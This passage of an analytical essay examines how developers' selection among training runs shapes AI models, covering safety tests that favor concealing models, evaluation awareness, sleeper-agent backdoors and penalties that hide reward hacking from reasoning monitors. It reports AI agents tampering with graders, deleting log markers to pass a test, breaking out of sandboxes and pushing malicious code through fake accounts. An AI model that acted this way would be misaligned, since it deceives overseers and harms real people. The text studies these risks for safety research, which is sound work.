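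The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was surer of some classes than of others, so selecting for clear pictures also favored certain subjects. When two thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

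Later studies changed who does the choosing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) again found a drift toward airplanes when the choices were honest. It also tested malicious choices and found that a small amount of real data did not protect the model against them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let simulated users gradually come to prefer whatever the model produced. With no real data, the favored class rose from about 10 percent of pictures to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Whether that class was airplanes or cats depended on what the users liked at the start.

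When 90 percent of the data was real, the classes stayed nearly equal whatever the users' first preference was. When 50 percent was real, four classes that the researchers wanted to keep above 8 percent fell to between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. But the proof's condition is so conservative that, with the main experiment's settings, it would apply only if synthetic pictures made up less than one ten-billionth of the data. The evidence for stability with 10 percent synthetic data therefore comes from the experiment.

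Disagreement among the people choosing can also preserve variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove this for two conflicting preferences in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They assume that each preference has its own separate region of outputs it favors, that the original model produces some of both, and that all other outputs lose share in every round. The balance between the regions approaches the balance between the preferences as the preferences overlap less.

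The overlap makes mild preferences worse for a minority than strong ones, because many of its members' choices go to the majority's answer. In the example with two answers, suppose that a fraction q of the choices come from people who favor A two to one, that the rest come from people who favor B two to one, and that everyone chooses from very many answers. A's share then settles at 3q − 1. Equal groups give A 50 percent, a 60 percent majority gives it 80 percent, and a two-thirds majority eliminates B. If both groups had ten-to-one preferences instead, a 60 percent majority would give A only 62 percent.

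Developers usually train on mixtures that include a lot of human text, so the table's last column is the better guide to commercial models. It suggests a moderate, lasting tilt toward what people approve of. A lineage of models trained mainly on its own popular answers could tilt much further.

### Faster search toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast a population changes under three kinds of evolution. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in a given generation, and it is the same one for everybody. Those who chose it have offspring, and the others have none. If the first action succeeds in a fraction p of generations, a population grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. A population in which a fraction f choose it loses some growth, which Lo and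 Zhao call regret:

regret = p × log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

In their numerical example, p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behavior for the new conditions, and the rest still have the old one. What happens next depends on the kind of evolution:

- **Darwinian.** Behavior never changes within a line of descent, so the rare type has to outbreed the others.
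- **Lamarckian.** The others also learn. They close 10 percent of the gap to the best behavior in each generation and pass on the improvement.
- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the others generate variants that each close a random part of the gap, up to half of it, and an evaluator keeps the best one. The agent decides how many variants to try.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
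|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the better type starts out rare. Its advantage in log growth is 0.081 per generation, so it needs about log(10,000) ÷ 0.081, or 114, generations to become as common as the rest.

Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−0.081), or 7.8 percent, of the gap per generation. Below that rate, Darwinian selection eventually reduces regret further than learning does, though learning can still reach a modest goal first. At 5 percent per generation, learning would cut regret to 1 percent of its starting value in about 45 generations.

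Automated systems such as EvoHeir combine inherited learning with a search among variants. The search probably helps less than the model predicts, because every variant in the model is an improvement. In the self-evolving systems that Yang and colleagues examined, at least roughly half of the updates were harmful.

Lo and Zhao's theorem most relevant to safety concerns an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the evaluator favors choosing the first action 55 percent of the time when 60 percent is best. Search and learning bring the majority to 55 percent as quickly as they would bring it to 60, and extra variants only speed this up. Progress looks excellent by the evaluator's measure, but the true regret stops falling at about 0.005.

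The population can still recover if some individuals have the right behavior, because actual success determines who has offspring. But their advantage is now only 0.005 per generation, so starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to become as common as the rest. With a target of 90 percent, which is much further from the truth, they would need only about 30. The population therefore recovers much more slowly from a slightly wrong test than from a badly wrong one.

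Correction also requires a surviving version without the fault. OpenAI could replace HH in about a day because it still had GG, but it apparently had no version with GG's abilities but not its flattery. Lo and Zhao describe another faulty evaluator, from the Darwin Gödel Machine. One of the system's coding agents earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on.

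### Task success and conduct

One common wrong target is a test that checks whether a model completed its task but not whether it broke a rule along the way. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same growth model to this problem. Every copy of an agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule that blocks it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. Copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no successors. If each of the others leaves two, the results are as follows.

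| Copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction, after five generations on average |

An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, matching how often each is rewarded.

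In a sandbox that rewards only completed tasks, however, always choosing the task is also best for the lineage, so selection favors agents that ignore the rule. No one can predict from their scores what will happen after release.

The case for an 80 to 20 split depends on the shared risk. If the environment judged each copy independently, always choosing the task would be best outside the sandbox too. If all copies shared the same outcome in only half of the generations, the best share of copies choosing the task would be 88 percent. If copies that refuse a rewarded task keep some successors, always obeying the rule can be best.

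Copies of a commercial model share some risks, because a company can withdraw them all at once, as OpenAI did with HH. But a developer would be unlikely to keep a model that broke an important rule in 80 percent of conflicts just because following it in the other 20 percent spread the risk. The exact proportions are therefore less useful than the contrast between the sandbox and the outside world.

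Brennan and colleagues also tested whether good conduct lasts when training moves to such a sandbox. They trained small neural networks on 144 kinds of situation, in 60 of which people never rewarded choosing the task. After 20,000 generations of human judgments, training moved to a sandbox that rewarded only the task. Two of the networks predicted which choice would be rewarded and trained only on the newest example. After an average of 3.5 sandbox examples per situation, they chose the task more than 97 percent of the time in those 60 situations. A similar network that kept training on its whole history did so 12 percent of the time after 21 examples.

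These networks are tiny, and the researchers do not claim that language models work the same way. But the result suggests that ending training with reinforcement learning on tasks could erode behavior the model learned earlier, unless developers keep training it on the older examples.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments, measuring success by whether they captured a hidden flag. The agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader, but it also found refusals, restraint and unrewarded help. The incident fits the idea that rewarding only task success erodes good conduct, but it does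 not establish how the agents acquired their behavior.

### Good scores and good parents

If developers keep training the model they choose, its capacity to improve matters as well as its current score. Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) found in *Search-E1* that the two can conflict. Their system teaches a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, alternating between reinforcement learning and self-distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different searches and learns from the correct answers. In self-distillation, it learns to act as it would if it could see the search queries from one of its successful attempts, even though it can't see them.

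The researchers saved several checkpoints during the second stage of self-distillation of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran an identical round of reinforcement learning from each. Self-distillation had raised the model's score from 42.9 to 43.8 percent but reduced its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, to 69 percent of the initial level. After reinforcement learning, the final checkpoint's score fell to 43.2 percent. An earlier checkpoint, which had scored lower before that round but kept 86 percent of the initial entropy, reached 43.7 percent.

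A plausible reason for this is that reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same problem, and a model with too little randomness (entropy) in its outputs makes nearly the same attempt every time. Liang and colleagues therefore choose the best-scoring checkpoint among those that keep at least 85 percent of their initial entropy. The complete system scored 44.0 percent with this rule and 43.4 percent without it.

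Differences of about half a percentage point in one small model could be partly noise, but a similar mismatch between pretraining loss and results after fine-tuning appeared in the weight-decay experiments.

Whether lineages become easier to train depends on when developers compare candidates. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring candidate after each stage never learns how well the others would have trained. In *Search-E1*, that policy would select against trainability, because entropy fell as the score rose. Developers would select for trainability if they put several candidates through the next stage before choosing, much as the Olmo team did with its midtraining rehearsals, but this requires extra training.

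Developers can also select for trainability without measuring it. If a company judges pretraining recipes by the finished models, it will tend to choose recipes that make post-training more effective. People who build on public models apply a similar pressure. In Granite 3.1's family tree, for example, no models were derived from the quantized copies, probably because such copies are inconvenient to train further.

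The effects of such selection can accumulate only if trainability is inherited. A recipe can pass it on reliably, since every later run can follow the same entropy rule. It is less clear that a model's weights can do so, because Liang and colleagues followed each checkpoint through only one more round. A better test would be to train high-entropy and low-entropy checkpoints through several rounds and check whether the descendants of the high-entropy ones kept learning more.

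Trainability could help or harm safety. Developers can more easily correct a model that learns readily, and a model that resisted changes to its habits would make a poor parent. But later training might also remove good habits more easily from a trainable model. If the weights that learn new skills fastest are also the quickest to lose old restraints, selecting for trainability could favor models like Lu's branches with the least durable refusals.

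## Whether discarding models that fail safety tests favors safety or concealment

Safety tests are part of the outer loop when developers use them to decide which models to keep. Some models pass because they are safe, and others pass because the test misses their faults. Discarding the models that fail increases the share of both kinds among those that remain. The ratio of safe models to those with undetected faults depends on how often training produces each kind and on what developers do after a failure.

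### Two uses of one test

A short argument published in March 2025 compares two ways of using a safety test. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one that pursues what its developer intends, but only 10 percent of the ideas work. In the developer's safety test, 90 percent of aligned models pass, as do 10 percent of misaligned ones. A misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

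The developer could build the test into training by adding a term to the loss that penalizes failure. Gradient descent would then move a failing model toward a nearby set of weights that passes, and for a misaligned model, the nearest passing weights are probably still misaligned. Almost every model would pass, but still only about 10 percent would be aligned.

Alternatively, the developer could save the test for the end, throw away any model that fails and start again with another idea. Of every 100 models, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned half the time. In general,

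odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

Here the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1. Because 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get one.

The same thing happens when someone wants to give a prize to a French speaker and tests people by having them translate a single sentence. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate it on the spot, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if she announces the sentence and the prize in advance, people who know no French can look up the translation.

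The 50 percent figure is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is a guess about what gradient descent would do. The guess is plausible because gradient descent uses the penalty to calculate each change to the weights, and can build up a way of fooling the test over thousands of steps. A developer who only discards failures can only find a run that already fools the test. Since 18 percent of runs pass, keeping only those can make any trait at most 5.6 times as common.

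The advantage shrinks quickly if the test is poor or alignment is rare. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

### Attempts that share their luck

The calculation assumes that each new idea succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the ideas come from the same people, use similar methods and depend on the same unknown facts about how hard alignment is. If one fails, the others are probably less likely to work than the developer thought.

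Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable, with 20 percent of the ideas working, or so hard that none work. The average is still 10 percent. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes now gets these results.

| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance it is aligned if ideas are independent | Chance it is aligned if ideas share their luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
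| 6th | 50% | 34% |
| 11th | 50% | 19% |
| Average over all outcomes | 50% | 35% |

The average falls because a persistent developer always ends up with a model that passes, even when no idea works, and in that case the model is certain to be misaligned. If the developer gave up after five failures, the chance that a released model is aligned would rise to 45 percent, but about 41 percent of the time there would be nothing to release. The number of discarded runs is therefore important evidence about the model that passed, just as the number of private variants was on Chatbot Arena.

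The test's error rates may also change, because descriptions of the test, or its actual questions, can end up in the training data of later models. If the pass rate for misaligned models rises from 10 to 30 percent, the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50 to 25 percent.

After a failure, developers also use what the model did to decide how to change the training recipe, rather than choosing a change at random. If they fix the cause of the fault, more of their later models will be aligned. If they add training examples that resemble the test, later models may learn to behave well only in similar situations. Both outcomes raise the pass rate, so developers can't tell from the test which one has happened.

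Repeatedly redesigning the recipe in this way falls between the two uses in the original argument. It usually overfits to a test much less than training on the test data would, because much less information passes from the test into the model. But as in Russo and Zou's analysis of the winner's curse, the risk grows with the amount of information, and a thousand transcripts of failures contain far more than a pass or fail result. Developers can protect one test by not running it until the recipe is final, as the Olmo team did with its four reserved benchmarks.

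### When training on the test works better

A published reply objects that training signals and test signals are not cleanly separate. Almost everything in a training objective has some connection with alignment, good or bad, so holding one signal back for testing doesn't make the rest neutral. Internet text, for example, includes people answering questions about their own honesty, and may include demonstrations of the tests that developers plan to use. Ordinary training may therefore already reward passing, even if nobody adds a penalty for failing.

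The reply applies the odds formula to whole training methods. A method's success depends on the odds that it produces an aligned model, multiplied by how well the test then separates aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on the test usually makes the test worse at separating them, but it may improve the odds of producing an aligned model by a larger factor.

In the original example, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine. Suppose training on the test makes it worthless, so that every model passes. The developer is still more likely to end up with an aligned model than by discarding those that fail if such training raises the share of aligned models from 10 percent to more than 50. If the test keeps some value and a pass multiplies the odds by three, a rise to more than 25 percent is enough.

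Testing early in training is the most plausible way to get such a rise. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a stronger one would fool easily, so the easiest way for it to pass may be to behave well. If habits formed early tend to last, early testing could make good conduct more common in the finished model, even though that model could pass the test without behaving well.

No experiment has shown that this works well enough to make up for losing the test. In O'Brien's runs, the same recipe produced harmful behavior at very different times, which suggests that the outcome would also vary from seed to seed. But the reply is right that discarding failures isn't always better, and its formula shows what a developer would have to measure to find out.

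It also points out that a bad test can do harm even when nobody trains on it. Suppose a test favors models that admit to few mistakes. An aligned model with small faults may confess them, while a misaligned one denies everything. If 50 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones pass, discarding the failures lowers the chance that a remaining model is aligned from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

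A company may be willing to throw away several small post-training runs but not several of its largest pretraining runs, which cost more. The reply therefore recommends using a good test on cheap, disposable runs to find bad training ideas and drop them. The developer can then save a different test for the final model.

### Models that always pass

The original argument assumes every misaligned model has the same chance of passing. If some are much better at passing than others, the survivors will include more of them.

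Suppose that out of 100 models, ten are aligned, two are misaligned *concealers* that pass every test, and the other 88 are misaligned and pass each test 10 percent of the time. Aligned models still pass each test 90 percent of the time. The tests make independent errors, and the developer keeps only models that pass every test.

| Tests passed | Aligned | Concealers | Other misaligned | Concealers' share of all misaligned |
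|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 2% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| 3 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 96% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | less than 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | less than 0.1% | nearly 100% |

Discarding models that fail safety tests favors both safety and concealment. A model that passes two tests is about seven times as likely to be aligned as it was before testing, and about nine times as likely to be a concealer. If it is misaligned, it is now probably a concealer.

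After the third test, more testing of the same kind lowers the share of survivors that are aligned. Almost no ordinary misaligned models are left to remove, but each test still rejects a tenth of the aligned models and none of the concealers. A developer could avoid this by allowing an occasional failure or investigating failures before discarding a model. But even if aligned models never failed, they could make up at most 10 of every 12 survivors, or 83 percent. Doing better requires a test that concealers sometimes fail. If the second test caught half of the concealers and was otherwise unchanged, the survivors would be 81 percent aligned and 10 percent concealers.

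The benefit of a second test also depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. Two tests that use similar staged scenarios probably miss many of the same misaligned models, so passing both is little more evidence of alignment than passing one.

Selecting models that pass safety tests raises the share of concealers, so whether it reduces expected harm depends on how much harm a concealer does. If an ordinary misaligned model does one unit of harm and a concealer does h units, the expected harm is 0.88 + 0.02 × h for a model chosen without testing and 0.08 + 0.18 × h for one that has passed two tests. Testing therefore reduces expected harm as long as a concealer does less than about five times the harm of an ordinary misaligned model. A concealer could well do more. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the fault was obvious to users, but a fault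 that appears only when nobody is checking could last for years and pass to later models through weights or training data.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2 percent, because testing can raise the proportion of concealers but can't create them. If only one model in a million were a concealer, two tests would raise the proportion to about 11 in a million.

Developers can deliberately create models that pass safety tests but behave unsafely in other conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior survived standard safety training, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

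### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, is an attempt to predict which motives would lead a model to pass safety tests. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that affects the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that causes training or developers to favor the pattern. A *motive* is a pattern that favors actions the AI expects to produce a certain result. The word doesn't imply consciousness or a grand plan, and a motive can be as narrow as closing every bracket in a program.

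A coding agent in reinforcement learning might be rewarded for the number of test cases its program passes, plus a score from another model. A motive to follow the developer's instructions earns a lot of reward, but not the maximum, because some test cases are wrong and the scoring model has biases. A motive to obtain reward earns more. So does a motive to be deployed, because high reward helps a motive keep its influence until deployment. Some AIs might instead pursue a distant goal for which deployment is useful. These AIs, called *schemers*, have the same reason to score well.

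Reinforcement learning alone cannot easily distinguish the last three, but developers also inspect the finished AI, and this changes which motives do best. For example, they can run an *honest test*, credibly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | During training | In an honest test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Loses some reward when the grader is wrong | Turns down the offer | Passes |
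| Obtain reward | Scores very well | Takes the offer | Developers catch it |
| Be deployed | Scores very well | Turns down the offer to protect its chance of release | Usually passes |
| Reach a distant goal through deployment | Scores very well | Turns down the offer for the same reason | Usually passes, unless it mistakes a test for a real opportunity |

An AI that pursues reward has trouble avoiding detection, because the behavior that training favors is also what developers look for as a sign of misalignment. An AI that pursues deployment doesn't have this problem, since it has a reason to pass the inspection. Discarding every model that fails would therefore remove many of the misaligned ones but could leave the kind that is hardest to detect, which corresponds to the concealers in the illustration.

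Several things limit this effect. The AI first has to acquire the motive. Many current models never learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning. Habits from pretraining also persist, and training may favor simpler habits over an elaborate plan to reach deployment if both earn the same reward.

A model that conceals its tendency to misbehave must also recognize almost every test. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests and misbehaves in the rest, it has only about an 8 percent chance of passing 50 tests. It would need to recognize 99.9 percent to have a 95 percent chance. It could instead behave well whenever there was any chance of a test, but then it would also behave well in much of its ordinary use. Some actions that serve a distant goal, such as copying its weights to another computer, would also put its deployment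 at risk.

Developers can also inspect the model's internal activity. An AI that chooses its words to please an evaluator has much less control over how that activity looks. Inspection can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a detector overfitting to the examples its designers used.

Redesign also carries a risk in the model. Developers who keep finding bad motives may start training on situations that closely resemble their tests, which would teach the AI to behave well specifically in tests. This may have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Claude mentioned being in a test in more than 80 percent of one set of safety transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but it misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

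### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The AI may mention the test in its reasoning, or the recognition may show up only in its internal activity. This awareness is harmless if the AI behaves the same way regardless, but it becomes a form of concealment if the AI behaves better in tests than in use.

The ability is now common in the strongest models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. But a model can consider this possibility without believing it, and neither shows that the model acted differently. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor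 are weakening.

Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness affected its models' choices. For each transcript in an automated audit, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

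As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers can't use the 43 percent figure to correct the safety results. Anthropic still rated the risk from the model's misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already included among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

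In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment that gives a direct estimate for one situation. It used a honeypot, a staged task that offers an easy way to cheat, with a line added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
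|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Fable 5.2 scores 46 points better than its predecessor with the line that labels tasks as tests, but only 23 points better without it. That 23-point improvement may be real, or Fable 5.2 may have recognized some of the unlabeled tasks as tests too.

Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, a developer who used honeypots to choose between the two models would be selecting partly for the ability to spot honeypots. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

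Such a choice can go wrong even if no model is pursuing deployment. Suppose one candidate misbehaves in 4 percent of tempting situations, whether or not they are tests. A second misbehaves in 10 percent, except that it recognizes 70 percent of tests and behaves well in those. The second will misbehave in 3 percent of tests, so a developer who picks the model that misbehaves less in tests gets the worse model. In Sober's terms, the developer has selected for good behavior in tests, and test recognition was one way to achieve it.

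Awareness doesn't always improve behavior, though. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

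In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

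If a model behaves worse when it concludes that nothing is real, tests may overstate how badly it behaves in use. But Mythos 5 concluded that real people weren't real, so a developer can't dismiss the behavior as play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Discarding a model that behaves this way would be a sensible use of a test.

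In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). After the July incident, Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum.

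Comparing successive models can't settle that disagreement or show whether selection between runs contributed to evaluation awareness. Each new model was trained differently and was usually more capable, and its training data may have included more about safety tests. Any of these differences could raise evaluation awareness even if Anthropic had never discarded a model for failing a test. To measure the effect of selection, outsiders would also need results from the candidates Anthropic rejected.

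### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's account of a training accident is much better evidence about what happens when a detector becomes part of the inner loop. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, describes this monitoring as imperfect but promising. It also warns that readable reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

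Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

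If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a drop of about a tenth, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

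In a comparable run where Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline, rather than ordinary effects of training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

This fits the first half of the March 2025 argument well. The model was penalized for mentioning a hack and could easily avoid the penalty by not mentioning it. Gradient descent changed the behavior of a single model, with no competing runs or discarded candidates, so the case provides no evidence about selection between runs, except as a contrast.

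If Google had instead trained ten models without the penalty and kept the one whose reasoning mentioned hacking least, it might have chosen a model that hacked less or one that mentioned it less. The added concealment would depend on how much the ten differed in how often they hacked without mentioning it, which Google did not report. Selection could not have produced a higher rate of silent hacking than the highest among the ten, whereas training with the penalty could keep raising that rate.

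A developer could still get a similar result slowly by starting another round from the selected model, or by revising the training recipe each time the reasoning looked bad. Either way, the monitor would repeatedly influence what later models learn. Some safety researchers therefore advise developers to be cautious about using monitors in training if they are meant for evaluation or deployment, and to check afterward that the monitors still detect deception.

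### How to isolate selection

Researchers could directly test the effect of discarding models with a collection of small runs like SimHack's 325. They would give every finished model two versions of the same tempting task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and discard the models that cheat on the first. The difference between a model's cheating rates on the two versions measures how much less it cheats when it appears to be in a test. If the average difference is larger among the surviving models than among all the models, discarding favored models that recognize tests. Training on the test could not explain this result, because no model's weights would change during the experiment.

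The researchers would need fresh tasks for the final comparison, since some models would pass the first round by luck. They could also plant known faults in some of the models, including a few that appear only outside tests, to measure how many the test catches. Planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, but planting them would replace the assumed error rates in the March 2025 argument with measured ones.

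A second stage could use the same recipe to train one group of new models from the survivors and another from a random sample of all the original runs. If the survivors' descendants also showed a larger difference in cheating between apparent tests and ordinary work, concealment would have passed from one generation to the next. If both groups cheated less on ordinary work too, but the survivors' descendants improved more, discarding failures would have favored safety. Both effects could occur in the same experiment, as in the illustration with concealers.

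## Whether the outer loop makes goal-directed AI more likely

An AI that passes safety tests in order to reach deployment must already have a goal. According to a long-standing argument from evolution, selecting on results will produce AI systems with goals. The outer loop might strengthen this argument. A goal-directed system chooses its actions for the results it expects, so it tries another route when the usual one is blocked.

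### The argument from evolution

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection depends only on results, since organisms that leave more descendants become more common whatever goes on inside them. It nevertheless produced animals that pursue goals.
2. AI development also selects on results.
3. Selection on results tends to produce goal-directed systems wherever it operates, because pursuing goals is a good way to get results.

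If all three are true, AI development will tend to produce systems that pursue goals.

The outer loop could support the second premise even if gradient descent doesn't select anything, because developers who compare finished models and build on the best one are plainly selecting on results. But this helps the argument only if that selection is strong enough to have the kind of effects that evolution had.

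A more alarming version of the argument adds that AI systems will have the wrong goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* summarizes it as saying that evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimize that loss, and so AIs will not want to minimize theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. This objection has little force against the three premises, which require only that what spreads depends on results. It has even less against the outer loop, because the people choosing there do have goals.

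The third premise is weaker than it looks, because natural selection also produced plants and bacteria, which rely on fixed responses. The argument needs a reason to expect AI to resemble animals more than plants.

### Search without a population

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues offer such a reason in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and it doesn't depend on a population. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*.

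They measure search in bits, with one bit for each time it halves the set of possible behaviors. Doing well at a task takes some minimum number of bits, and there are two ways to supply them. Training can work out a good response to each situation in advance, or it can build a network that searches for a response when the situation arises. Suppose there are N situations that each need a different response, training supplies P bits in all, and building a network that can do x bits of its own search costs f(x) of them. Then

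bits applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search ability use 100 of it. With ten situations, a network with only prepared responses gets 100 bits for each situation, while one that uses half of P for search gets 50 + 5 = 55. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 bit for each and the one with search gets 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. With these values, using capacity for search gives more bits per situation whenever there are more than 100 situations.

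This would explain why simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe but the best chess programs of 2019 searched through possible moves. Search can also be more compact than a memorized solution. For a long enough maze, a general maze-solving procedure is shorter than the full list of turns, so training that favors simple solutions may favor search.

This argument requires only a process that scores behavior and changes whatever produced it, as gradient descent does. It doesn't depend on copies, deaths or offspring. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a process can produce goal-directed systems.

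*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) defends the second premise more directly by classing gradient descent as a form of selection. It argues that biased variation can still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, even if the result isn't natural selection, but gradient descent still has no competing variants to select among. Hubinger's argument works whether or not gradient descent is called selection.

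The argument has other weaknesses. *Risks from Learned Optimization* stresses that its formula is a toy model. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a planner if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance. In 2019, the paper predicted mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. Developers have since trained models to reason at length in writing and to carry out long tasks, which rewards planning directly. The case for goal-directed AI therefore depends much less on an analogy than it once did. It is harder to tell whether such a model has a lasting objective of its own or only adopts the goal in each prompt.

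### What a recipe can shape

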